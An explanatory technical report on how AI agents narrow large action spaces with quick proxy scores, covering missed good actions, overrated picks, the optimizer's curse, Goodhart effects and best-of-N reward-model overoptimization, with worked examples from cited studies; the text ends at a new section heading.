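# How AI agents miss good actions and pick bad ones when cheap scores screen their options

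## How does an AI agent narrow down what it considers doing?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions one after another and observing the result of each. An action may be a move in a board game, a click on a web page, a shell command, or a call to an outside tool such as a calendar. In most settings, the agent has far more actions available than it can examine carefully, so it uses quick, fallible scores to select a few for closer examination. This can lead to an *omission*, where a good action never reaches close examination, or a *bad pick*, where the agent chooses a poor action because its score is too high.

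### Why an agent cannot examine everything

An agent's options are easiest to count in board games. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, while the figures for Go are about 250 and 150 (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). A game with b legal moves per position and d moves in total has roughly b^d possible sequences, or about 10^123 for chess and 10^360 for Go, which is too many for any computer to work through.

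AlphaGo, the program that paper introduced, used two networks to reduce its search. A policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, narrowed the search to moves that looked plausible. A value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, made the search shallower, because the program no longer had to play each line to its end. One run of the value network came close to the accuracy of playing out games with a strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation.

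A chess or Go program can list its legal moves. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models in text environments where the list of actions can grow long. A simulated shopping site offered 3 to 10 actions at a time, a household simulator 30 to 40, and a simulated science laboratory 400 to 600. The models were given either the full list or a short set of templates to fill in, such as "move [OBJ] to [OBJ]". On average, they scored 33.4 points higher with the full list in the household and 8.1 points higher with the templates in the laboratory. The two environments differ in more than the length of their lists, but performance also fell when the researchers added distractor actions to the lists, so a long list can hurt performance even when a model can read every option.

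An agent at a command line has no list of possible actions to choose from. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the model writes text at each turn and a parser extracts the shell command from it. The 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard can form about 4 × 10^39 different strings of 20 characters. Most of these are not valid shell commands, but nobody can list all the ones that are. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), defines the action space of such an agent as free-form text, tool calls and moves in an environment, and adds that a single action may be a sequence of simpler ones.

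### The steps from many actions to one

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for comparing agents built on language models, divides each decision into proposal, evaluation, selection and execution. Agents that search usually evaluate twice, so this report uses a slightly longer sequence: the agent generates or retrieves candidates, gives each a quick score, keeps a shortlist, evaluates the shortlist fully, and acts.

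The web agent in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) goes through all five steps. On any page it can click an element, type any text into a field, or open any address. The program first prompts a language model 20 times for the next action. The different actions in those 20 answers form the *candidate set*, the actions an agent generates or retrieves at one decision, before it ranks any of them. The program keeps the five actions that came up most often and carries out each one on the website. A second prompted model then uses screenshots of the resulting pages to estimate, between 0 and 1, how likely each is to fulfil the task. The search continues from the most promising page until it finds a page that scores high enough or reaches its search limit. The agent then goes to the best page found.

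The count in the second step is a *proxy*, an easily computed score that stands in for an action's true value. It measures how readily the model writes the action down, which is related to what the action would achieve but not the same. Sampling and counting together make up the *screen*, the step that decides which actions get further attention. The five actions that remain are the *shortlist*. Carrying them out and judging the results is the *full evaluation*, which takes much more work, so the screen spares the agent from doing it for every action.

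Even a "full" evaluation can depend on an estimate. Koh and colleagues' agent visits the pages, but it still relies on a model's estimate of which page is best, and that estimate can be wrong. The agent can therefore make a bad pick after the screen as well as during it.

Many agents skip most of these steps. ReAct, an early and widely copied design, reasons in text and then proposes one action, with no evaluation or selection stage. The only screening happens when the language model samples that action. *ToolTree*, a more recent paper on planning sequences of tool calls, still describes the usual practice in tool planning as greedy and reactive. At the other extreme, SayCan, a kitchen robot, scores all 551 skills in its fixed repertoire, so none of them can be dropped before scoring.

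### Where options drop out

An agent can first lose good actions during *sampling*. If it draws candidates from a policy, it draws them in proportion to their *priors*, the probabilities the policy gives to actions before any search. An action with a low prior may never be drawn, and the chance of missing it depends on the prior and the number of draws. Some sampling methods also exclude actions entirely. Koh and colleagues used nucleus sampling at 0.95, which restricts each next word-piece to the smallest group of likely ones whose probabilities add up to 95%. A command that needs a word-piece outside that group cannot appear, however many samples the agent draws, unless the reasoning the model writes beforehand shifts the probabilities enough to include it.

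An agent can consider only a small sample of its possible actions and still perform almost as well. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) trained a Go program that searched only a sample of the 362 possible actions at each position. With 50 samples, it was nearly as strong as a version that considered them all, while smaller samples did worse. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few and three were nearly enough. These results come from single training runs and measure overall performance, so a program that scores well could still miss the one move that matters in an unusual position.

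The policy that plays best may not be the best one for screening. AlphaGo had two policy networks, one trained on human games and a stronger one that beat it in more than 80% of their games. The search worked better with the weaker network. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best move. A screen that concentrates on one option can leave the search too few others to examine.

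*Retrieval* loses options in a different way. An agent with access to thousands of tools cannot keep every tool's description in its context, so it searches a catalogue. According to *Tool search tool*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, most definitions stay out of the model's context, and the model picks from the search results, which include up to five tools by default. Anthropic's related guide, *tool search*, says that the catalogue may hold up to 10,000 tools and that the search matches a request against tool names and descriptions. The guide warns that a tool named "query_slack" will surface for a narrower range of requests than one named "search_slack_messages", so the model will have fewer chances to consider it.

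Anthropic reports that this screen cut token use by 85% and, in internal tests with large tool libraries, raised the accuracy of its Opus 4 model from 49% to 74%. These are the company's figures for its own product, but they fit what Xu and colleagues found about long lists.

A *top-k ranking* can remove the right action even when the agent starts with every option. In one set-up in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), the model receives all admissible actions and picks the K most likely to help. A world model then predicts the next state for only those K actions, and the final choice is based on its predictions. Surprising actions look weakest at the ranking stage, so the ranking can drop an action whose merit would show only in the world model's prediction.

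Finally, a search over several steps involves *pruning*, in which the program drops an action and everything that might follow from it. Koh and colleagues' agent keeps up to five actions per page, which makes up to 30 pages after two steps, but its budget allows it to evaluate only 20, so some of the shortlist never gets a full evaluation. The program also loses a good plan if it drops any step in it, so a screen that is tolerable for a single decision can be much worse for a long plan.

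### A worked example: 4, 7, 8, 8

Game24 is a puzzle in which the player must reach 24 from four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A step combines two numbers and leaves three. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, take 4, 7, 8 and 8 and suppose that a language model has scored three possible first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Score | Can it reach 24? |
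|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No; the nearest result is 27 |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No; the nearest result is 23 |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes: 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24 |

The two "No" entries are easy to check because there are at most 108 ways to combine three numbers. Three numbers give three pairs, each pair gives at most six results (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients), and combining each result with the remaining number gives at most six more. For the first two rows, none of these yields 24. A rule that keeps the two highest scores keeps both of these rows and discards the only one that can reach 24.

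This is a *selection failure*, meaning the agent discarded a good action that was in its candidate set. If the model had proposed only the first two steps, the result would have been the same, but it would have been a *generation failure*, because the candidate set would have contained no good action. A better scorer or a longer shortlist can fix a selection failure but not a generation failure.

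The puzzle also shows that the generator can contribute to a failure that looks like the scorer's fault. The generator supplied only one good first step, 8 ÷ 8, so when the top-two rule discarded it, no good option was left. At least five other first steps lead to 24: 8 − 7, 7 × 8, 4 + 7, 8 − 4 and 4 × 8. For example, 8 − 7 = 1, then 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 × 8 = 24. Starting with 7 × 8 = 56, one can subtract 4 × 8 = 32 to get 24. If the candidate set had included a few of these steps, discarding 8 ÷ 8 would probably not have mattered.

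One way to measure a screen is *recall at k*, the share of the good or needed options found among the top k. Recall at 2 is zero and recall at 3 is 100% when only the three candidates in the table are counted, but recall at 3 is at most one in six when every good first step in the puzzle is counted. The second figure for recall at 3 is less misleading, but it requires knowing about options the agent never produced, which is feasible for a puzzle with at most 36 first steps and hard for a shell command.

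The scores in the example are invented, but Qian and colleagues ran an experiment with real ones, on 24 maps of 50 cities for which they had computed the shortest round trip. A language model scored the candidates for the next city 16 times, and the researchers averaged the scores for each candidate. When the right next city was not the nearest, keeping only the top four candidates removed it in 64.4% of decisions, and keeping the top six removed it in 39.1%. This is less serious than losing the last route to 24, because the traveller still gets home by a longer way. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one left the right city's average rank unchanged at 5.11. Averaging reduces random error, so most of this error was not random. This is what a *blind spot* looks like, a kind of action that the screen leaves out every time the situation recurs, not just by chance on some tries.

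### Ranking and pruning

A ranking only sets the order in which an agent examines its options. An agent that examined all three Game24 branches in order of score would waste effort on two dead ends and then find the answer in the third. If it pruned using the same scores, it could lose the answer, because, as Qian and colleagues point out, the program does not explore a discarded branch again in that run unless it later generates the branch anew. The action remains available and may turn up again from another state, but the search does not go back to look for it. A score may therefore be good enough for ranking two options but too weak to justify discarding one of them. In the example, the gap between first and last was six points out of 82, and a cutoff set to tolerate a gap of that size would have kept the branch.

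AlphaGo's search favors some moves without ruling out the rest. At each step it follows the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found for that move so far, and a bonus proportional to its prior divided by one plus the number of earlier visits. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more, so the search can still try a move with a low prior if it runs long enough. Hubert and colleagues note that MuZero, a successor that uses the same kind of rule, visits only the high-prior moves when it has few simulations, which in effect excludes the low-prior ones.

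## How likely is a shortlist to lose the best option?

An agent can lose its best option by never drawing it or by ranking it too low. Simple formulas give the chance of each if the errors are random. Drawing more candidates or scoring each one several times reduces random errors, but neither corrects a scorer that misjudges the same kind of option every time.

### Drawing too few candidates

Suppose that a policy gives an action the prior p and that the agent draws N candidates independently. Each draw misses the action with probability 1 − p, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the action turns up at least once is therefore

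1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action has a prior of 1 in 10,000, eight draws have a 0.08% chance of including it. A 95% chance of including an action with prior p takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) draws, which is close to 3/p when p is small. For this action, the agent would need about 30,000 draws.

| Prior | Found in 8 draws | Found in 20 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 88% | 29 |
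| 1 in 100 | 8% | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.2% | about 30,000 |

The web agent of Koh and colleagues, described above, draws 20 times per page. It will usually miss an action that has a 1 in 100 chance of coming up on each draw, and an action that comes up only once may still not be among the five the agent keeps.

Such low priors are not unusual for a language model, because it writes an action piece by piece. If a command has ten word-pieces and the model gives each a probability of 40%, the whole command has a prior of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. If several strings carry out the same action, their probabilities add up, so the action can be much more likely than any one of them.

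Independent draws also waste samples on repeats. A policy that puts 90% of its probability on one action will return that action about 27,000 times in 30,000 draws. If the agent could instead list actions from highest prior to lowest, it would reach the 1-in-10,000 action within the first 10,000, because at most 10,000 actions can have a prior that high.

The formula also assumes that an action's prior is the same in every situation. Suppose an action has an average prior of 1 in 10. If its prior is 1 in 10 everywhere, eight draws find it 57% of the time. If the policy instead gives it a probability of 1 in one situation out of ten and 0 in the other nine, eight draws find it only 10% of the time, and more draws don't help. The average prior is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Nucleus sampling can produce zeros of this kind because it excludes unlikely word-pieces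 altogether.

### Ranking the best option too low

Suppose that an agent scores 1,000 candidates with a proxy and keeps the top ten. To estimate the risk of losing the best one, put the true values and the scores each on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and assume that together they follow a bell curve. Let r be the correlation between score and value, which is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a useless one. An option with true value v then receives the score

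r × v + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the best option lies three standard deviations above the mean. Its score has a mean of 3r and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The top ten of 1,000 are the top 1%, and 1% of a bell curve lies above 2.326, so the best option survives if its score exceeds 2.326. The chance of that is

Φ((3r − 2.326) / √(1 − r²))

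where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same formula covers longer shortlists with a lower cutoff, 1.645 for the top 50 and 1.282 for the top 100.

| Correlation of score and value | Survives a top 10 | Survives a top 50 | Survives a top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 orders most pairs of options correctly, but a shortlist of its top ten still misses the best option 45% of the time. Extending the shortlist to 50 reduces that to 10% but requires five times as many full evaluations. With a correlation of 0.5, even a shortlist of 100 doesn't give much confidence that the best option is included.

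Three standard deviations is slightly low, since the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Using 3.24 raises the best option's chances of making the top ten to 21%, 67% and 91%.

A more serious weakness of the model is that it treats the error as equally large for every option. Suppose that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 underrates one unusual kind of option by a full standard deviation. If the best option is of that kind, its chance of surviving the top-ten cut falls from 80% to 8%. The overall correlation would hardly change if only a few of the 1,000 options were affected, so someone who tested the proxy on a random sample would probably not notice. (Errors in the other direction let overrated options onto the shortlist, which the next section takes up.)

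### Losing a plan one step at a time

If a screen keeps the right action 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it keeps every right action in a 20-step plan with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. To raise that to 90%, it would have to keep the right action 99.5% of the time at each step.

This calculation assumes that each step has only one acceptable action, and many more plans survive when there are alternatives. If a screen keeps any given good action 80% of the time, about 1% of 20-step plans survive with one good action per step. With two per step, the screen loses both only 4% of the time, and 44% of plans survive. The 44% figure assumes that the screen loses the two actions independently, but a scorer that underrates one cautious first action, for example, may well underrate another.

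### When a good option will do

For many tasks, the agent does not need the best option. Engineers face a similar problem when they choose among a huge number of designs for a factory or a communication network and can test each design only with a slow, noisy simulation. *Ordinal optimization*, an approach that dates from 1992, relaxes the goal from finding the best design to finding any design in, say, the top 5%. It compares designs by rank without trying to measure how good each one is. Chin (2019) presents it as a complement to traditional methods for problems with "little hope" of finding the global optimum. It offers a high probability that the selected subset contains at least one acceptable option.

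An option drawn at random has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, so 59 random draws have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one such option. This is true whether there are ten thousand options or ten billion. But to have the same chance of finding the single best of a million options, an agent with no clue which is best must examine 950,000 of them.

Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, start from 1,000 random designs. The probability that none of these is in the top 5% of all possible designs is about 5 × 10^-23. They then ask how many of the 1,000 an engineer should select for closer study. If the engineer picks at random, 67 designs have a 99% chance of including at least one of the true top 67, and 48 designs have a 90% chance of including at least one of the true top 48. Selecting by a noisy ranking raises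 these chances, as long as the ranking's errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every design.

The risk from screening depends on whether the agent needs the best option or only a good one. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, with a correlation of 0.5, a top-ten shortlist keeps the best option only 17% of the time, but it contains at least one of the 50 best options about 99% of the time. If those 50 are nearly as good as each other, the screen does little harm.

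A design's rank does not show how close its performance is to the best. Lau and Ho stress that their method concerns the top few percent of designs, not the top few percent of performance values, and that the two can differ greatly. They also point out that a design in the top 1% of a space of 10^10 can still be up to 10^8 places from the optimum, and that finding a single rare design remains hard without some knowledge of where to look.

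When an action can only succeed or fail, the number of draws an agent needs depends on how often a drawn action would succeed. If one drawn command in 20 would repair a server, 59 draws will probably include a working one, but if only one in a million would, the agent needs about three million draws for the same chance. An agent that plays chess may face both kinds of decision in one game, with a dozen reasonable moves in a quiet position and later only one move that avoids checkmate.

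Rare, high-stakes decisions can account for most of the loss from screening. Suppose that losing the best option lowers the result by one point in 99 out of 100 decisions and by 1,000 points in the other one. If the screen is equally likely to lose the best option in each decision, that one decision accounts for about 91% of the expected loss. A test that counts how often the screen keeps the best option weights all 100 decisions equally.

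### Errors that rescoring cannot remove

Scoring each option several times and taking the average reduces random error. If the error is purely random, averaging 16 scores divides its variance by 16. In the example of 1,000 candidates, this would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.92 and the best option's chance of surviving a top-ten cut from 17% to 86%.

Qian and colleagues analyze what happens when part of the error stays the same each time. They assume that the scorer's average score for any option is within L of the option's true value. L bounds the scorer's *bias*, the part of its error that does not average out. After n scores, their rule puts an interval around each option's average. The interval's half-width is L, which stays fixed, plus an allowance for random error, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The rule deletes an option only when its interval lies wholly below another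 option's by more than a tolerance, the loss the user has chosen to accept.

Suppose now that the agent has averaged so many scores that random error has practically vanished, and let the true gap between the best option and a worse one be Δ. Bias may have lowered the best option's average by L and raised the worse one's by L, which leaves a visible gap of only Δ − 2L. The two intervals use up another 2L, because the rule has to allow for bias without knowing its direction. The theorem therefore certifies deletion only if

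Δ > 4L + tolerance

With scores out of 100, a bias of up to 5 points and a tolerance of 2, the true gap has to exceed 22 points. The program cannot measure the true gap, but it can check whether the averages differ by more than 2L plus the tolerance, which is 12 points here. In the previous section's Game24 example, the first and last options were six points apart. Even with no tolerance and unlimited rescoring, that difference would justify deleting the last option only if the scorer's bias were below 3 points.

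When the gap is below 2L, no method can be reliable in every case, however many scores it collects. Qian and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, option A is worth 60 and B is worth 50, but the scorer underrates A by 5 and overrates B by 5. In the second, the values and errors are swapped. Both options' scores average 55 in both worlds, so they contain no information about which option is better. For gaps between 2L and 4L plus the tolerance, the theory neither guarantees deletion nor rules out a correct choice.

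The theorem is hard to apply because nobody knows L. The bound has to hold for every option, so a scorer that is accurate almost everywhere but underrates one rare kind of option by 40 points has an L of at least 40. On a 100-point scale, the rule can then certify almost no deletions. In practice, Qian and colleagues set a cutoff from past tasks instead of estimating L, a method discussed in a later section.

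The travelling-salesman study from the previous section tests whether real scores behave like this, using a small language model, Ministral-3-14B, as the scorer. On each of the 24 maps, the researchers selected four uniformly distributed control decisions and four "conflict" decisions, where the next city on the shortest trip was not the nearest one. They chose these decisions before seeing any scores, so the model's mistakes did not influence the selection. The main analysis covers the 96 control and 87 conflict decisions that had exactly eight candidates and a full set of 16 scores.

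| | Right city's average rank (of 8) | Lost when keeping 4 | Lost when keeping 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from random choice | 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Control, 1 score | 4.64 | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Control, 16 scores | 4.58 | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Conflict, 1 score | 5.11 | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Conflict, 16 scores | 5.11 | 64.4% | 39.1% |

The first row is simple arithmetic and gives a baseline for the others. The model did about as well as a lottery at control decisions and worse at conflict decisions. It could do worse because Lau and Ho's blind-selection floor holds only when errors are the same for every kind of option, and the model's were not. At conflict decisions, averaging reduced the mean gap between the top score and the right city's score from 20.5 points to 12.3, but it did not move that city up the ranking.

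These rates are a poor guide to screens in general, because the model performs at chance even on ordinary decisions, and the conflict decisions are by design the ones where a short-sighted preference for the nearest city goes wrong. A better scorer would lose the best option less often. The finding that averaging doesn't help does carry over, and it fits the theorem.

The study also gives a small test of the compounding formula. If losses are independent, top-six cuts at four control decisions per map should keep the right city throughout on 0.76^4, or 33%, of the maps, and they did on 8 of the 24 (33%). For top-four cuts the formula gives 5%, but 4 of the 24 maps (17%) kept the right city throughout. Losses may have clustered on the harder maps, or the difference may be chance. At conflict decisions, one map kept the right city throughout with top-six cuts and none did with top-four cuts.

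### How a blind spot lasts

An agent that learns from experience can often correct a scorer that is too generous. It tries the overrated option, gets a disappointing result, and lowers the score. But if the scorer underrates an option and the screen removes it, the agent never sees how well that option would have done, so the score stays too low.

*Greedy Is Enough* (Majumdar, 2026), a mathematical study of agents with very many tools, gives a lower bound on how many times an agent must try an action to learn whether it is useful. If an action changes the reward by an amount b, and the reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, no method can reliably tell the action from a useless one without trying it on the order of 1/b² times. For an effect of 0.1, that is roughly a hundred tries. If the screen lets the action through once in 10,000 decisions, the agent needs about a million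 decisions to get those tries, and if the screen never lets it through, the agent cannot learn its effect however much experience it has.

Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people, who also solve problems by thinking of a few options and then examining those. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) built a puzzle whose best action is easy to recognize but hard to think of. The player moves around a small train yard for five steps, earns one or two points for each piece of cargo pushed onto a target, and loses points when a train hits something. The player can flip a switch to turn the train, and any collision stops the train.

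Participants first practiced on 60 ordinary puzzles. Switching a train away from cargo was the right move in some of them, but pushing cargo in front of a train was never worthwhile. The test then added two new kinds of puzzle. In one, the best move was to switch the train away from valuable cargo and into low-value cargo. In the other, it was to push low-value cargo into the train's path to stop the train before it reached the valuable cargo. Both moves involve the same sacrifice, and the researchers made the possible gain equal too.

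In the first experiment, people solved 94.5% of the switching sacrifices but only 62.5% of the pushing ones. After solving their first pushing puzzle, participants became about 13% more likely to solve later ones, but there was no such increase for switching puzzles. This suggests that the difficulty was thinking of the push, because players who had considered pushing and rejected it would have had no reason to change their minds after one success.

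A second experiment varied the time available. Participants solved 36.9% of the pushing sacrifices when they had seven seconds to finish, and 59.7% when they had to wait seven seconds before starting. The solve rate for the switching sacrifices rose less, from 84.3% to 96.3%. More time lets a person consider more options, so the larger gain on the pushing sacrifices fits the same explanation.

The third experiment compared people who had practiced with people who had not, all under time pressure and with fewer chances to learn during the test. Practice raised success on the switching sacrifices from 53.1% to 66.0%, but success on the pushing sacrifices barely changed, at 15.6% without practice and 17.4% with it. People must therefore have had the blind spot before they saw the practice puzzles.

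Zhang and colleagues then built a program with the same two stages. A neural network, trained on 200,000 puzzles of the kinds used for practice, estimated the value of each move, and a planner used those estimates to choose which sequences to simulate first. With few simulations, the program did much worse on the pushing sacrifices than on the other puzzles, but the difference shrank with more simulations. When the researchers removed the network's estimates, the program did better on the pushing sacrifices and worse on all the other puzzles.

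The network's errors explain why. Both kinds of sacrifice lay outside its training, so it overrated the switching ones and underrated the pushing ones. The planner soon simulated the overrated switching moves and lowered their estimated values, but still ranked them as the best available. It seldom simulated the underrated pushing moves early on, so it didn't correct their low estimates.

The evidence from people is indirect because nobody can observe which moves a participant considered. Some may have thought of the push and misjudged it. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely in such a simple puzzle, and a two-stage model fitted the participants' choices better than a model that used only learned estimates or one that used only simulation. The researchers also excluded about a third of the participants in each experiment, mostly for not finishing or for very low scores. The mechanism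 is much clearer in the program, where they could inspect the estimates directly.

### A case for pruning anyway

An agent with thousands of tools has to ignore most of them most of the time, which does no harm if most of them are useless for its work. Majumdar states this argument formally. Suppose an agent has M actions, d numbers describe its situation, and the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of those numbers. The *sparsity assumption* is that only k of the M actions have any nonzero weights, with k much smaller than M. The other actions never affect the reward, so an agent that knew which k mattered could delete the rest without losing any reward.

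A simple procedure can find the right k actions in a record of past situations, actions and rewards. It picks the action whose record best accounts for the variation in reward, refits its estimates, then picks the action that best accounts for the remaining variation, and continues until it has k actions. Majumdar proves that under certain conditions the procedure identifies exactly the right k, with probability at least 1 − 1/M². The number of records required grows in proportion to k × d × log M, so going from a thousand tools to a million only doubles it. The agent can then choose among the k actions almost as well as if it had considered all M.

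*Greedy Is Enough* also gives a lower bound on the number of tries needed to find a useful action, which Majumdar presents as showing what happens without sparsity. If one action out of M raises the average reward by Δ and the others do nothing, any method needs on the order of M/Δ² tries to identify the useful one with probability two thirds. For 10,000 tools and an effect of half a standard deviation, that is on the order of 40,000 tries.

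The two results are compatible only because one of the guarantee's conditions is that the record already contains enough tries of every useful action. Without this condition they would contradict each other, since a problem with a single useful action is as sparse as a problem can be. An agent that does not yet know which actions are useful has to try all of them, so the number of tries it needs again grows in proportion to M. The guarantee therefore supports pruning after broad exploration, but not using a screen to decide what the agent explores in the first place.

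The sparsity assumption rests on the observation that deployed agents use a few tools repeatedly and leave most tools unused. This would happen if the unused tools were useless, but also if a screen kept hiding them, and we can't tell which from usage logs alone.

The reward model also poorly represents rare decisive actions. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action that matters at all has some effect in almost every situation, unlike a tool that does nothing for 9,999 requests and is indispensable for the next one. The guarantee also requires every useful action to have an effect above a minimum size, and such a tool would have almost no effect on average. Majumdar allows a fast approximate screen within the procedure when M is large, provided the screen keeps all k useful actions.

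## Why can the option that survives screening be a very poor one?

An option may get the top score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. The more options an agent compares, the more likely it is that a large error decides the winner. If the scorer's errors are small and regular, the winner is usually no worse than mediocre. The winner can be very poor if the scorer makes rare, large errors, or if it is least reliable on unusual options, which a wide search is likely to find.

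### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This is true even if every estimate is right on average (unbiased), because picking the highest estimate favors options that happen to be overestimated.

When three options are all worth the same and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The problem shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is 0.54 too high on average. When they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their earlier paper, which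 had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation mistake.

The curse grows slowly with the number of options. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest of N errors averages roughly σ × √(2 ln N). This formula gives 3.0σ for 100 options and 5.3σ for a million, slightly above the exact averages of 2.5σ and 4.9σ.

Suppose one option is worth 1, all the others are worth 0, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

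| Rivals | Good option wins | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67% | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| 99 | 32% | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| 999 | 12% | 1.65 | 0.12 |

As the number of competing options rises from 9 to 999, the winning score goes up by almost half and the winner's true value falls by more than four fifths. An agent that looked only at its scores would conclude that the wider search had found a better option.

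The example is an unfavorable case because every added candidate is worthless. If one in every ten candidates were good, going from 10 candidates to 100 would raise the chance of picking a good one from 67% to about 93%, because any of the ten good options could get a lucky score. If scoring errors follow a bell curve, drawing more candidates does harm mainly when good options are scarce.

### Rare, large errors

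If a score's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a worthless option can outscore a good one, but a disastrous option practically never will. An option worth −4 would need an error of ten standard deviations to score 1, which happens less than once in 10^23 tries.

Now suppose the scorer also misreads one option in 1,000 and gives it a score of 10, whatever it is worth. The chance that a set contains a misread option is 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Whenever the set contains one, a misread option wins, and it is as likely as any other option to be a disaster. The scorer is still accurate 99.9% of the time, so a test on a few hundred random options could easily miss the fault.

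*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It treats each score as the option's true value plus an independent error, and examines the average true value of the options scoring above a cutoff as the cutoff rises. This setup also fairly describes a strict screen. The result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

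An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true values, then as the cutoff rises, the average value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options. The strictest screen is then no better than a random pick, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail is thin enough, as a bell curve's is, and the true values have no upper limit, the average value above the cutoff rises without bound as the cutoff rises.

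Kwa and colleagues also looked at which case applies to two reward models, networks trained to predict how much people will like a piece of text. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random word-pieces were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings that would get undeservedly high scores. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary text, and the chat model would almost never have written it.

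These results are more reassuring about ordinary text from that chat model than about screens in general. The researchers measured the tail of the scores, which suggests but does not prove that the error is thin-tailed. The proofs about cutoffs also assume that a score's error is unrelated to the option's true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice.

### How many candidates to draw

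Best-of-N is the simplest form of this screening. It samples N candidates and takes the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested it using one reward model as a stand-in for the true value and other reward models, trained on its labels, as proxies. As N grew, the true score of the selected text rose to a peak and then declined.

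They fitted the gain in true score with the formula

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants and d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the model would normally write. For best-of-N, d² is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 60 candidates, for example, the gain disappears completely only at about 690,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for other sizes.

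Training the proxy on more data raises the highest true gain, but with strongly diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits this maximum as a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use two quantities to explain why there is a peak. The first is the *coverage* coefficient, C, which is the probability of an answer under a better target policy divided by its probability under the agent's policy, averaged over the target's answers. If the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the only good answer and the target always gives it, C is 100. A large C therefore means that the agent seldom produces the answers it needs. The second quantity, ε, is the scorer's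 root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the agent's policy.

For true values and scores between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough relative to C, the expected shortfall of best-of-N compared with the target is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

The left-hand part is the risk that none of the N candidates is good, which shrinks as N grows. The right-hand part is the damage from scoring errors. Choosing one of N draws makes any answer at most N times as likely as it was under the policy, so selection can multiply the mean squared error by at most N and the typical error by at most √N.

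The bound is lowest when N is about (C × ln(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, cutting the scorer's error to one eighth makes this number of candidates four times as large. The agent would need to know C and ε to apply this formula, and both differ from one request to the next.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any large N, there are problems on which best-of-N loses about √N × ε, even though the policy often produces good answers. In these worst cases, the scorer's errors fall on rare answers that appear only in large samples. More candidates helped in the earlier example, where there was a steady supply of good options and the errors were equal for all options.

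### Bad picks at every step of a search

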